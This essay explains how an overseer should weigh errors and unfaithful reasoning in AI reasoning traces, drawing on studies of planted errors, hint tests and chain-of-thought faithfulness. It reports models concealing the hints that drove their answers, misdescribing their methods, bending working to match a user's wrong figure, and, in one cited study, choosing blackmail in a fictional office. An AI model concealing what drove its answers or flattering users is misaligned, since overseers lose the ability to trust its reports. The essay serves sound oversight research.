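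For an AI's answer, h is the claim that the answer is right and n is the absence of a sound argument in the trace. In mathematics a wrong answer can't have a sound argument, so P(n | not-h) is 1. If every trace without a sound argument contains an error, P(n | h) is e. The faint-praise argument is then the same as the updating formula, plus an explanation of why e differs between models. A model that almost always finds a valid argument when it has the right answer has a low e, so an error in its reasoning lowers confidence more than the same error from a less capable model. But the more capable model usually also has a higher p, which raises confidence in its answer.

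The difference between models can be large. *AgentLens* (2026) scored the working process of coding agents and classed some successful runs as "lucky" because the process was poor, for example when an agent repeated similar actions until one worked. The lucky share of successful runs ranged from 0.5 to 23.2 per cent, depending on the model. A poor process isn't the same as a false step, but if e varied that much, a confirmed error would lower confidence in one model's answer from 0.65 to 0.01 and in another's to 0.30.

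An error in an AI's argument is only weak evidence against its answer when right answers often come with poor arguments. A model may recognise a right answer from its training without being able to derive it, much as a doctor may recognise a rash. It may have a good argument but give a short, careless one because the user asked for brevity, or a summariser may have dropped the step that made the argument work. The error is also weak evidence if the reasoning trace contains a second argument that holds up.

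### Auditing only unwelcome conclusions

So far the overseer has checked traces regardless of their conclusions. Now suppose a model assesses 200 building designs. It calls 100 safe and 100 unsafe, and is right 65 per cent of the time in each group. The developer's overseer wants to build, so she reads the reasoning only when the model calls a design unsafe. Assume for illustration that e is 0.156, as in physics, and that she finds every error.

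She finds errors behind all 35 of the wrong "unsafe" verdicts and 10 of the 65 right ones. She discards those 45 verdicts and accepts the other 55, which are all right. She also accepts the 100 "safe" verdicts unread, although 35 of them are wrong. Of the 155 verdicts she now relies on, 65 per cent are "safe", although only half of the 200 designs are safe. All her remaining mistakes are unsafe designs that she believes are safe. If she also treats the 45 designs with discarded verdicts as safe, she makes 10 more mistakes of this kind.

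She followed the formula correctly each time she discarded a verdict, because a verdict with a confirmed error had only a 22 per cent chance of being right. Someone who reviewed her audits one by one would find nothing wrong. The bias comes from the audits she didn't do, and it would remain even if she correctly gave each unread verdict a credence of 0.65.

Selective auditing can also distort the search for errors. If the overseer reads welcome arguments once but rereads unwelcome ones until she finds a fault, she will eventually find something in most of the unwelcome ones, whether they are right or wrong. Then e and f both approach 1, and finding an error is no longer evidence about the answer. Model checkers can have a similar problem. When Yeadon and colleagues misled model checkers about the right answer, the checkers reported errors in sound reasoning. To learn something from an error,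 an overseer should set the amount of checking before she knows the conclusion.

It can make sense to check some answers more closely than others, because a surprising answer starts with a low p and a mistake in one direction may do far more harm. In the building example, though, the dangerous mistake is a false "safe" verdict, so the developer's overseer checked the wrong half. If she can't check everything, she could audit most of the "safe" verdicts and a random sample of the rest.

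### When nobody knows the rates

Overseers rarely know p and e, and the rates vary a great deal, even within one subject. *ProcessBench* (2024) reports human annotators' findings on AI solutions to four sets of mathematics problems, ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. The credences in the table are calculated on the assumption that every wrong answer has an error behind it.

| Problem set | Right answers with an error (e) | Credence, starting from 0.65 | Credence, starting from 0.95 |
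|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| MATH | 18.8% | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 0.49 | 0.91 |

An error in an easy problem should therefore lower confidence more than an error in a hard one if the overseer was equally confident in both answers, but she will usually have been more confident in the easy one. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained a very small model on artificial arithmetic problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. On problems like those in its training, right answers nearly always had valid traces. On the hardest problems, which needed more steps than any in its training, accuracy fell to 58 per cent, and 31.6 per cent of the right answers had invalid traces. If all the wrong answers there also had invalid traces, an invalid trace would leave a credence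 of 0.30 in the answer. Difficulty lowered p and raised e, and these changes partly offset each other.

For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had experts review 2,790 runs in which AI agents searched for information and wrote up an answer. They found errors in 36.9 per cent of the successful runs, even without counting failed searches or mistakes that the agent had recovered from.

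An overseer who can't give exact values for p and e can often give ranges, and these may be enough to decide whether to rely on the answer. Raising either p or e raises the final credence, so the two lowest values give its lower limit and the two highest give its upper limit. If p is between 0.5 and 0.7 and e is between 0.05 and 0.2, her credence after a confirmed error is between 0.05 and 0.32, and she should stop relying on the answer. If p is between 0.95 and 0.99 and e is between 0.3 and 0.6, her credence is between 0.85 and 0.98, which is good enough for many purposes. But if p is between 0.8 and 0.95 and e is between 0.1 and 0.5, her credence could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.90, so she doesn't know enough to keep or reject the answer and has reason to get it worked out again.

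She can also work backwards from the confidence she needs. If she started at 0.95 and needs at least 0.9 to act, e must be at least 0.47. She then only has to judge whether at least about half of the right answers to such questions have an error in their reasoning. That seems unlikely for a short calculation but may well be true for a trace of several hundred steps.

An organisation that uses a model regularly can measure e by having someone read the reasoning behind past answers that it now knows to be right. If 8 of 50 traces contain an error, the 95 per cent confidence interval for e runs from about 8 to 29 per cent. With p at 0.65, the final credence lies between 0.13 and 0.35, so 50 traces are enough to show that a flawed answer of this kind is probably wrong.

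An even simpler method, which doesn't require p or e, is to record how often answers turn out to be right despite a confirmed error in the reasoning. Rahman and colleagues did this for agents and found that 30.5 per cent of runs with at least one mistake still succeeded. The rate was 72 per cent in software engineering, where agents can notice their mistakes when tests fail, and 19 per cent in general computer use, where such feedback is scarcer. An overseer who applied the overall figure to coding agents would give up on far too many runs.

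Ranges don't solve the problem when an overseer has no records of similar questions. The range she can justify may then cover most of the scale, and the formula can only show that she doesn't know how far to lower her confidence. But she can usually see what kind of error the reasoning contains, so e should be the share of right answers whose reasoning contains that kind of error. This may be very different from the share whose reasoning contains any error.

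Among the competition traces, the right ones had only 0.17 "fatal" defects on average, so at most 17 per cent of them contained one. If nearly every wrong trace contained a fatal defect, finding one would lower credence from 0.80 to about 0.40 or less, whereas finding a defect of any severity would lower it to 0.58. However, Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the jury's severity labels were accurate.

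## Did the answer depend on the faulty step?

An error does the most damage when the answer depends on it. Miscalculating 3 × 14 as 44 made the ticket price wrong, but placing Pythagoras in the wrong century didn't affect the triangle's perimeter. A step is load-bearing if changing it would change the answer. Appeal courts make a similar judgment when they decide whether a mistake at trial affected the verdict. They can't rerun the trial without the mistake, but researchers can do almost exactly that with a language model.

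### Changing one step

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the tests that the later experiments build on. In one question, 30 per cent of "Huhulians" own a television, 24 per cent of those owners have at least four, and the task is to find the percentage of all Huhulians who have at least four. The model, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2 per cent. The researchers then had another model change the 24 to 20, deleted the rest of the reasoning and let the chatbot continue. It calculated 20 per cent of 30 per cent and got 6 per cent, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67 per cent, which shows that its answer depended on the altered step.

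The researchers also cut traces short and asked for an answer at once. On three sets of school science questions, the model's answer after a complete chain of thought differed from its answer without any reasoning less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with more than 60 per cent on algebra problems. Without writing anything down, the model could answer 82 to 96 per cent of the science questions correctly, but only 28 per cent of the algebra problems. On sums, where the researchers could set the difficulty, the written working mattered less as the sums got easier and the models got larger.

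A model's answers can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning barely improves their accuracy. On a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the answers depended on the reasoning more than in any other set except the algebra.

### Three things that can happen after an error

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a much larger version of the test. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue the same text, so it had no new turn in which to work out the answer from the question. On school arithmetic, they changed a number or an operator. On other questions, they changed the wording, for example by confidently asserting a wrong option, ruling out the right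 one or adding a misleading analogy.

Suppose someone changes the ticket trace to read 3 × 14 = 44 and has the model continue from there. The model may give the total as 48 without mentioning the error, which is a silent bypass. It may write "wait, 3 × 14 is 42" and then reach 48, which is an open correction. Or it may add 6 to 44 and answer 50, which is a propagated error.

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, and produced 21,238 continuations. Jia and Mu repeated it on two other small models. The table gives the share of continuations in which the error propagated and, in brackets, the model's ordinary accuracy on those questions.

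| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| Exam questions testing knowledge (MMLU) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed planted errors more often on questions that were harder for them. Llama, the weaker model, followed them more often than Gemma on every question set. Difficulty also mattered within a single set. Across 29 subjects in the knowledge exam, all with the same four-option format, the rate at which Gemma followed planted errors ranged from 7.5 per cent in high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent in global facts.

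The 40.9 per cent is probably too high. When two people read a random sample of the continuations, they found that errors had propagated in 24 per cent of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44 per cent under the automatic labels. The program had marked some right answers as wrong because they were words or option letters. The readers' rates for the other two sets were 15 per cent and zero, so the three sets stayed in the same order. Silent bypass is much harder to separate from open correction. Among continuations that kept the right answer, the share labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4 to 89 per cent, depending on how Jia and Mu worded the instructions to the labelling model.

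### Separating difficulty from the type of error

These rates mix two things, because only the school arithmetic had altered numbers. Jia and Mu therefore planted misleading statements in school arithmetic as well, and altered numbers in hard problems with several steps of arithmetic. These are the rates at which errors propagated in Gemma:

| Alteration | School arithmetic | Hard multistep arithmetic |
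|---|---|---|
| A number or operator changed | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| A misleading statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

With the same type of alteration, a changed number, the rate was 16 times higher on the hard problems. Across all the continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variation that a statistical model could explain, and the type of alteration accounted for 0.8 per cent.

That split makes the type of error look less important than it can be. On the hard arithmetic, a changed number was more than three times as likely to spoil the answer as a misleading sentence. On hard logic and counting tasks, changed numbers spoiled only 16 to 19 per cent of answers, and Jia and Mu suggest that the model ignored them as irrelevant. A model seems to rely more on its written working when a task is hard, but an error still has to be in the part of the working that the model is using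 to affect the answer.

Early errors also propagated more often than late ones. An error a quarter of the way through a trace propagated in 33.5 per cent of cases, compared with 22.5 per cent for an error three quarters of the way through, partly because a late error has fewer steps left to affect.

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) found earlier that models recover more often from obvious errors. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were all more likely to reach the right answer when a number in the trace was too high by 101 than when it was too high by 1. GPT-4 recovered most often when the altered number had appeared correctly earlier in the text, and least often when the wrong value appeared twice. Jia and Mu found that the size of a numerical change made little difference, though their changes were less obvious. An overseer should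 therefore worry more about a small, plausible error that later lines repeat than about an absurd figure that appears once.

### Models trained to reason

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model trained specifically for reasoning, followed planted errors less often than the other two models, even though it got fewer of the arithmetic and hard reasoning questions right in the first place. The rate at which it followed them also didn't rise steadily with difficulty. Jia and Mu dropped this model's shorter traces, which left only 1,603 continuations, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others.

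Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) provide broader evidence in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They tested nine open-weight reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic, and interfered with each model's own trace in seven ways. Two were harmless, inserting a correct step written by another model or paraphrasing the reasoning so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three inserted a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the opening of a chain of thought about something else. They intervened at five points in each trace and let the model finish eight times from each. They counted a model as having recovered if at least five of the eight answers were right.

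Nearly all the models recovered nearly all the time. Interference did more harm early in the trace than late, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Recovery depended most on which model finished the trace. QwQ-32B, one of the largest, recovered on 97 per cent of the problems when it took over disturbed traces begun by the smallest model, while the smallest model recovered on 67 per cent when it took over from QwQ-32B.

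The models often corrected errors openly. After a false claim about multiplying by 9, one wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and set up the correct equation. About 15 per cent of sentences in undisturbed reasoning expressed doubt. The share jumped after an interference, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy most consistently, even though it preserved the meaning. It removed much of the hedging, and the models then continued in the same confident style and stopped sooner. When "wait" or "let me check" appears after an error, a reader has reason to look for a correction further down.

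Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, so these high recovery rates apply to questions the models can answer. Judging by Jia and Mu's evidence, an error should do the least harm on those questions.

Accuracy fell sharply, however, in a harsher test. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave larger reasoning models a complete wrong solution as the start of their own thinking. The solutions were real mistakes by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and each ended in a wrong answer. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped a good deal, but the models still did far worse than when they solved the problems from scratch. Unlike a single bad step, which has sound material around it, a complete wrong solution leaves the model only its own fresh attempt to contradict the answer.

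### Right answers after a corrupted trace

Sometimes a reasoning model answers correctly without ever fixing a mistake in its trace. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put one arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's thinking. In one case the model carried the mistake through to a total of 20 dollars in its thinking, then gave the correct final answer, 18 dollars. Three DeepSeek-R1 models answered correctly without openly correcting the mistake in 55 to 78 per cent of the altered school problems, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6 per cent. A Qwen model openly corrected the mistake in 43 per cent and answered correctly without doing so in 20 per cent.

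The models also recovered on new problems that the researchers had written, so memorising the answers to these public problems does not fully explain the recoveries. Some recoveries persisted even when the researchers hid the question, leaving only the corrupted trace, so the models were not always ignoring the trace and solving the problem again at the end. Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect the mistake internally without mentioning it. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies these recoveries. Strengthening it raised the Qwen model's accuracy on altered problems from 77 to nearly 90 per cent, and weakening it lowered accuracy to just over 50 per cent.

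### What a bypassed error says about the answer

If the model would have given the same answer without the error, the error is a poor reason to reject that answer. But the overseer has also learned that something other than the step as written supported the answer, perhaps another part of the trace, a memorised result, a calculation the model never wrote down or a hint in the prompt.

This limits how much the rest of the text should reassure her. Suppose a model gets 86 per cent of questions of some kind right, and a well-written trace raises her confidence in an answer to 97 per cent. She then finds an error in the trace and establishes that the answer didn't depend on it. The error alone gives her little reason to go below 86 per cent. But if the answer also survives changes to the other steps, she has little reason to stay at 97 per cent, because the model would have given the same answer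 whatever the trace contained. She may keep the higher figure if she can check a correct argument in the trace for herself.

Jia and Mu draw a similar lesson for people who monitor models by reading their reasoning. On easy questions, errors in the written reasoning cause false alarms, and reasoning without errors may hide a shortcut. On hard questions, the written reasoning does affect the answer, so errors in it deserve attention, but the model is likely to carry an error through to its answer before anyone can intervene.

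### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Overseers could avoid a lot of testing if they could tell by reading which steps an answer depends on, but similar sentences can differ greatly in their effect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a long solution to a geometry problem. The model wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup," and later, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." The first sentence had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer, while the second raised it from about 52 to about 94 per cent.

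They measured this without planting errors. At each step they stopped the trace, let the model finish it 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. They called a step "consequential" if it clearly changed that share by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2 per cent of steps in traces from a small Qwen model were consequential. Traces for hard competition problems nearly always had at least one such step, while those for many easy problems had none, which fits the pattern in the experiments with planted errors.

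Other language models were bad at finding these steps from the text. The best one did better than chance, but its score on a standard measure of ranking quality was only a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the measurements. Training models for the task helped, mainly with wrong answers. Of the half a per cent of steps that the trained models rated most important, 55 to 60 per cent were consequential in traces with wrong answers, but only 8 to 16 per cent in traces with right ones. Du and colleagues didn't test people, who might do better or worse.

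A step can also be necessary without being consequential in this sense. If a model would work out 3 × 14 = 42 in every attempt, writing it down doesn't change the odds of reaching 48, although changing it to 44 might. Readers could therefore score poorly even if they can follow an argument and see which lines use which results. The poor scores do show that a sentence that sounds like a turning point often isn't one, so an overseer shouldn't judge an error's effect by how dramatic it looks.

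### Planted errors and a model's own

Most of this evidence comes from errors that researchers planted in good traces. They plant errors because natural ones are hard to control and planted ones have a known location, as *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains in describing a test of human readers. But an overseer deals with errors that the model made itself, which may behave differently.

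On school arithmetic problems, Gemma kept the right answer after 96 per cent of planted errors. Yet on the ProcessBench figures, finding a natural error in such a problem should lower credence in the answer from 0.65 to 0.06. These results are compatible because planting an error in the trace of a model that has just solved a problem gives no new evidence about whether the model can solve it. An error the model makes itself is a sign that it may not be able to.

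Phan and colleagues' figures support the same conclusion. In at most 1.9 per cent of the models' unaltered traces, the thinking reached a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right. Most unaltered traces had no wrong conclusion to recover from, so it is fairer to consider only those that did. On school problems, the final answer was right in roughly 5 to 11 per cent of these, depending on the model, still far below the 55 to 78 per cent that the DeepSeek-R1 models achieved after a planted mistake.

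Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in either the user's message or the model's own answer. On average, 14 models without reasoning training reached the right answer about 64.5 per cent less often when the error was in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of that gap, so the models could often have fixed these errors but didn't. Natural errors were harder for models to correct. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as if a user had made them, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent.

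*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) also reports that early errors in a model's own traces typically carry through to the end. But the study looked only at traces with wrong answers, so it left out any in which the model had recovered. The physics traces that Yeadon and colleagues marked suggest that natural errors can be harmless too, though mostly because the errors were outside the argument for the answer or the model later repaired them.

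Planted text can also have too little effect because it doesn't fit what the model would have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied models deciding whether to blackmail someone in a fictional office. Handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. The pattern was different in mathematics, where models carried on regardless after 9 per cent of the handwritten insertions and 32 per cent of their own. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes one way to reduce the mismatch, which is to make only small edits to each model's own text, such as adding a negation.

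The objection is therefore right that an overseer shouldn't take a 96 per cent survival rate for planted errors as the chance that an answer is right when its reasoning contains a natural error. The experiments are better evidence of how far answers depend on the written text. The link with difficulty also appears in Lanham and colleagues' shortened traces and Du and colleagues' unaltered ones, so it doesn't rest on planted errors alone.

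An overseer can apply Du and colleagues' method to an error she has found. She cuts the trace just before the error and lets the model finish it, say, 50 times, then does the same from just after the error. If 45 of the 50 attempts reach the original answer from either point, the error made little difference. If only 10 reach it from before the error but 45 do from after, the error probably led the model to that answer, although the answer could still be right for some other reason.

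This requires the raw trace and a way to make the model continue from a chosen point. Most closed models don't allow that, as Tsui notes, and their developers often withhold the raw reasoning. Without that access, she can still check which later lines of the visible text use the false claim. If the final answer relies on any of those lines, she should treat it as dependent on the faulty step. If it relies on none of them, the stated argument doesn't need the step, but she can't rule out that the step influenced the model in some other way.

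## What if the stated reasoning is not how the answer was reached?

A language model can give a right answer and then a false account of how it got there. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by the company, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how, it described the school method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The researchers traced the calculation inside the model and found two parallel routes. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a memorised table of single digits, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined these results to get 95, and neither route involved carrying a 1.

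The model's account of its method was untrue, but that is no reason to doubt the sum, because the method it actually used is a good way to add. The model also uses part of that method in other tasks. For example, the component for "6 plus 9" helps it work out the year of a journal issue from the volume number. When the researchers swapped in the component for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998 instead of 1995. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes, and that it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text.

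In a more worrying case from the same study, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model divided 4 by 5 internally, then wrote that the cosine was 0.8 as if it had calculated it. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the model changed its working to reach the new one. When the problem used the square root of 64 instead of the cosine, the model always found 8, whatever the user suggested.

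The model misdescribed its method in both the addition and the cosine problem, but it computed 95 from the numbers in the question and took 0.8 from whatever the user had typed. An overseer who learns that the stated reasoning isn't how the model reached its answer still has to ask how the model did reach it, and how often that method is right.

### The hint test

Lindsey and colleagues' tracing method gives a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and few overseers could use it. Most of the evidence on unfaithful reasoning comes from a test that doesn't require looking inside the model. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

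Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In one version, which Barez and colleagues describe, every example in the prompt had the right option in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the next question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and supported whichever option they had chosen. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the researchers compared similar cases that differed in one biasing feature. That feature changed the answers but didn't appear in the explanations, so the written reasoning alone couldn't account for the answers.

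In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and code that revealed how a grader would mark the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main result, which is that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought isn't necessarily complete.

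Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, on 498 questions. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The models disclosed 53.9 per cent of the hints that relied on pleasing the user, one of the lowest rates among the six kinds. These figures are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 hint-driven answers gave disclosure rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

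An overseer who can't see the raw reasoning will miss most of the models' acknowledgements of hints. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young also cites a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If other models behaved like that, most of the hints they didn't acknowledge would be ones that had improved the answer.

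### Unfaithful reasoning without a hint

These rates come from tests with planted hints, so they don't show how often reasoning is unfaithful in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to plain factual questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no, and had each model answer every question ten times.

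In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no, and its stated reason was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no, and its stated reason was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, but only 198 of those 324 "no" answers (61 per cent) were right.

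Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no, and it was less accurate on the question where that lean led to the wrong answer.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
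| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04% |

These models are all old, and current ones may have different rates. More thinking didn't always help. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget went from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate rose slightly because it invented reasons to answer some questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

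The bias might not come before the reasoning. Reversing a question might lead the model to recall different facts, and a different answer would follow from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is less likely, partly because models sometimes gave the same film different release dates in a way that kept the answer the same. They also found traces of the bias inside the model before it had written any reasoning, but they don't consider the matter settled. Under either explanation, the answer depends partly on how the user happened to phrase the question, and you can't tell that from the written argument.

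### Are unfaithful answers less often right?

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, two experts labelled more than a thousand traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful traces | 605 | 189 | 76% |
| Unfaithful traces | 185 | 204 | 48% |

On these figures, learning that a trace is unfaithful should lower credence in its answer from 0.67, the overall rate, to 0.48. But the label "unfaithful" covers two problems. About 58 per cent of the unfaithful traces had broken logic, such as skipped steps or contradictions, which could be linked to wrong answers even if the model had truthfully reported its thinking. Only 42 per cent seemed to justify an answer that the model had already chosen. Some of the gap may also reflect missing knowledge, because 123 of the 204 wrong answers with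 unfaithful traces were to factual and biology questions, where models tended to make up explanations when they didn't know enough.

Two other studies found no consistent link between faithfulness and accuracy. *RFEval* inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer into the reasoning of twelve models on seven kinds of task. A model counted as faithful if its reasoning and answer stayed consistent with each other and the inserted argument changed at least one of them. About half of the results failed this test. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between faithfulness and accuracy was only 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But this compares averages for whole models and tasks, so it doesn't show whether a particular unfaithful answer is more likely to be wrong. The test also fails a model that openly rejects the flawed argument and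 keeps its original answer, which most users would want it to do.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, scored individual responses for unfaithfulness. They mapped which earlier steps logically support each later one, then measured how much the model's answer also depended on steps outside that support. As a check, they told a model that an expert agreed with its answer and instructed it not to mention this. Its answers then correctly scored as more unfaithful.

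Liu and colleagues found that more unfaithful answers tended to have greater uncertainty in every model and question set, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. The link between unfaithfulness and correctness was inconsistent. For their largest model, right answers in mathematics scored as slightly more unfaithful than wrong ones, but on multi-step factual questions, a randomly chosen wrong answer would score as more unfaithful than a randomly chosen right one about 63 per cent of the time.

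*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar link with uncertainty. Unfaithful reasoning was more common on questions where the model had only a weak belief about the answer beforehand. Where its belief was strong, the model mostly gave the same answer with or without a chain of thought. So an overseer who has already lowered her credence because a question is hard for the model shouldn't lower it again by the full gap in the *FaithCoT-Bench* table.

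Lanham and colleagues point out that an explanation can still be faithful when the decision came first. A chess player may see a good move at once and then give the real reason for it.

### Credence should follow the hidden cause

Unfaithful answers can come from very different sources, which may be why these studies disagree. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) chose each hint at random from the options that the model had not picked. If a model gets 80 per cent of four-option questions right without hints, only about 7 per cent of such hints will be right, so most answers copied from them will be wrong. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models mathematics questions that they had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the right answer. Every answer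 correctly taken from a clue was therefore right. In either experiment, the model could leave the hint out of its written reasoning, and a reader could not tell from that omission whether the answer was right.

An overseer's credence in the answer should therefore depend on how reliable its hidden cause is. Suppose a client's note in the prompt recommends one of four options, and such notes are right half the time. If the overseer learns that the model copied its answer from the note, her credence should be 0.5, however convincing the stated reasoning is. The model would have written equally convincing reasoning for a wrong note, so the reasoning has a likelihood ratio of 1.

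The argument can still count if she can check it. The ticket sums, for example, prove the price is right even if the model copied it. Checking a case for hiring someone or buying a company protects her less, because a writer can often make a good case for either side without saying anything false.

These are some of the hidden causes an overseer might suspect:

| Hidden cause | How often the answer will be right | How to test for it |
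|---|---|---|
| Memory of a published answer | As often as the published answer, if the question is the same | Change the numbers or details |
| A calculation the model didn't write down | As often as the model is right on similar problems | Set similar problems with known answers |
| A note or hint in the prompt | As often as its author is right | Remove it, or change what it recommends |
| A tendency to agree with the user | As often as the user is right | State the opposite opinion |
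| A habit of saying yes or no | As often as that answer happens to be correct | Reverse the question |

Answers from memory or unwritten calculation are often right, but not always. A model that remembers the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm may wrongly give the same answer, 30 cm, when the legs are 6 cm and 12 cm. A hint can also be reliable. If it comes from a specialist who is right 95 per cent of the time, copying it may be better than the model working out the answer itself, although the overseer then learns only what the specialist thinks.

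If she can't tell which cause produced the answer, she can average their reliabilities, weighted by how likely each cause is. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a "no" came from memory, which is right 90 per cent of the time, and a 30 per cent chance that it came from a habit of saying no, which is right half the time. Her credence in the "no" should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.78.

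### Removing the influence and asking again

An overseer who suspects that the model copied its answer from the client's note can delete the note and ask the question again. She should do this in a new conversation, because the model's earlier answer could also act as a hint. She then learns whether the model copied, and she also has the model's own opinion to compare with the note.

Suppose the model is right 80 per cent of the time without a note, the note's author is right half the time, each spreads wrong answers evenly over the three wrong options, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the model gives the same answer without the note, either the model and the author are both right, with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, or both have made the same mistake, with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.03. Her credence in the answer rises from 0.5 to 0.92. If the model gives a different answer, her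 credence in the original falls to 0.18, and she should put 0.71 on the new one.

The answer may also change by chance, so she should repeat the question several times both with and without the note. It also helps to change the note's recommendation. If the model answers B when the recommendation is B and C when it is C, the note is clearly determining the answer. Lindsey and colleagues used this method to confirm that the cosine had come from the user's figure.

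Removing a note can also remove information that the model needs. If a referral contains both a doctor's opinion and the patient's blood results, the overseer should delete only the opinion. Otherwise, the new answer may be worse because the blood results are missing, even if the model never copied the opinion. The overseer also has to suspect a particular influence before she can remove it. The prompts that Arcuschin and colleagues used contained no hint to delete, and only the reversed questions exposed the bias.

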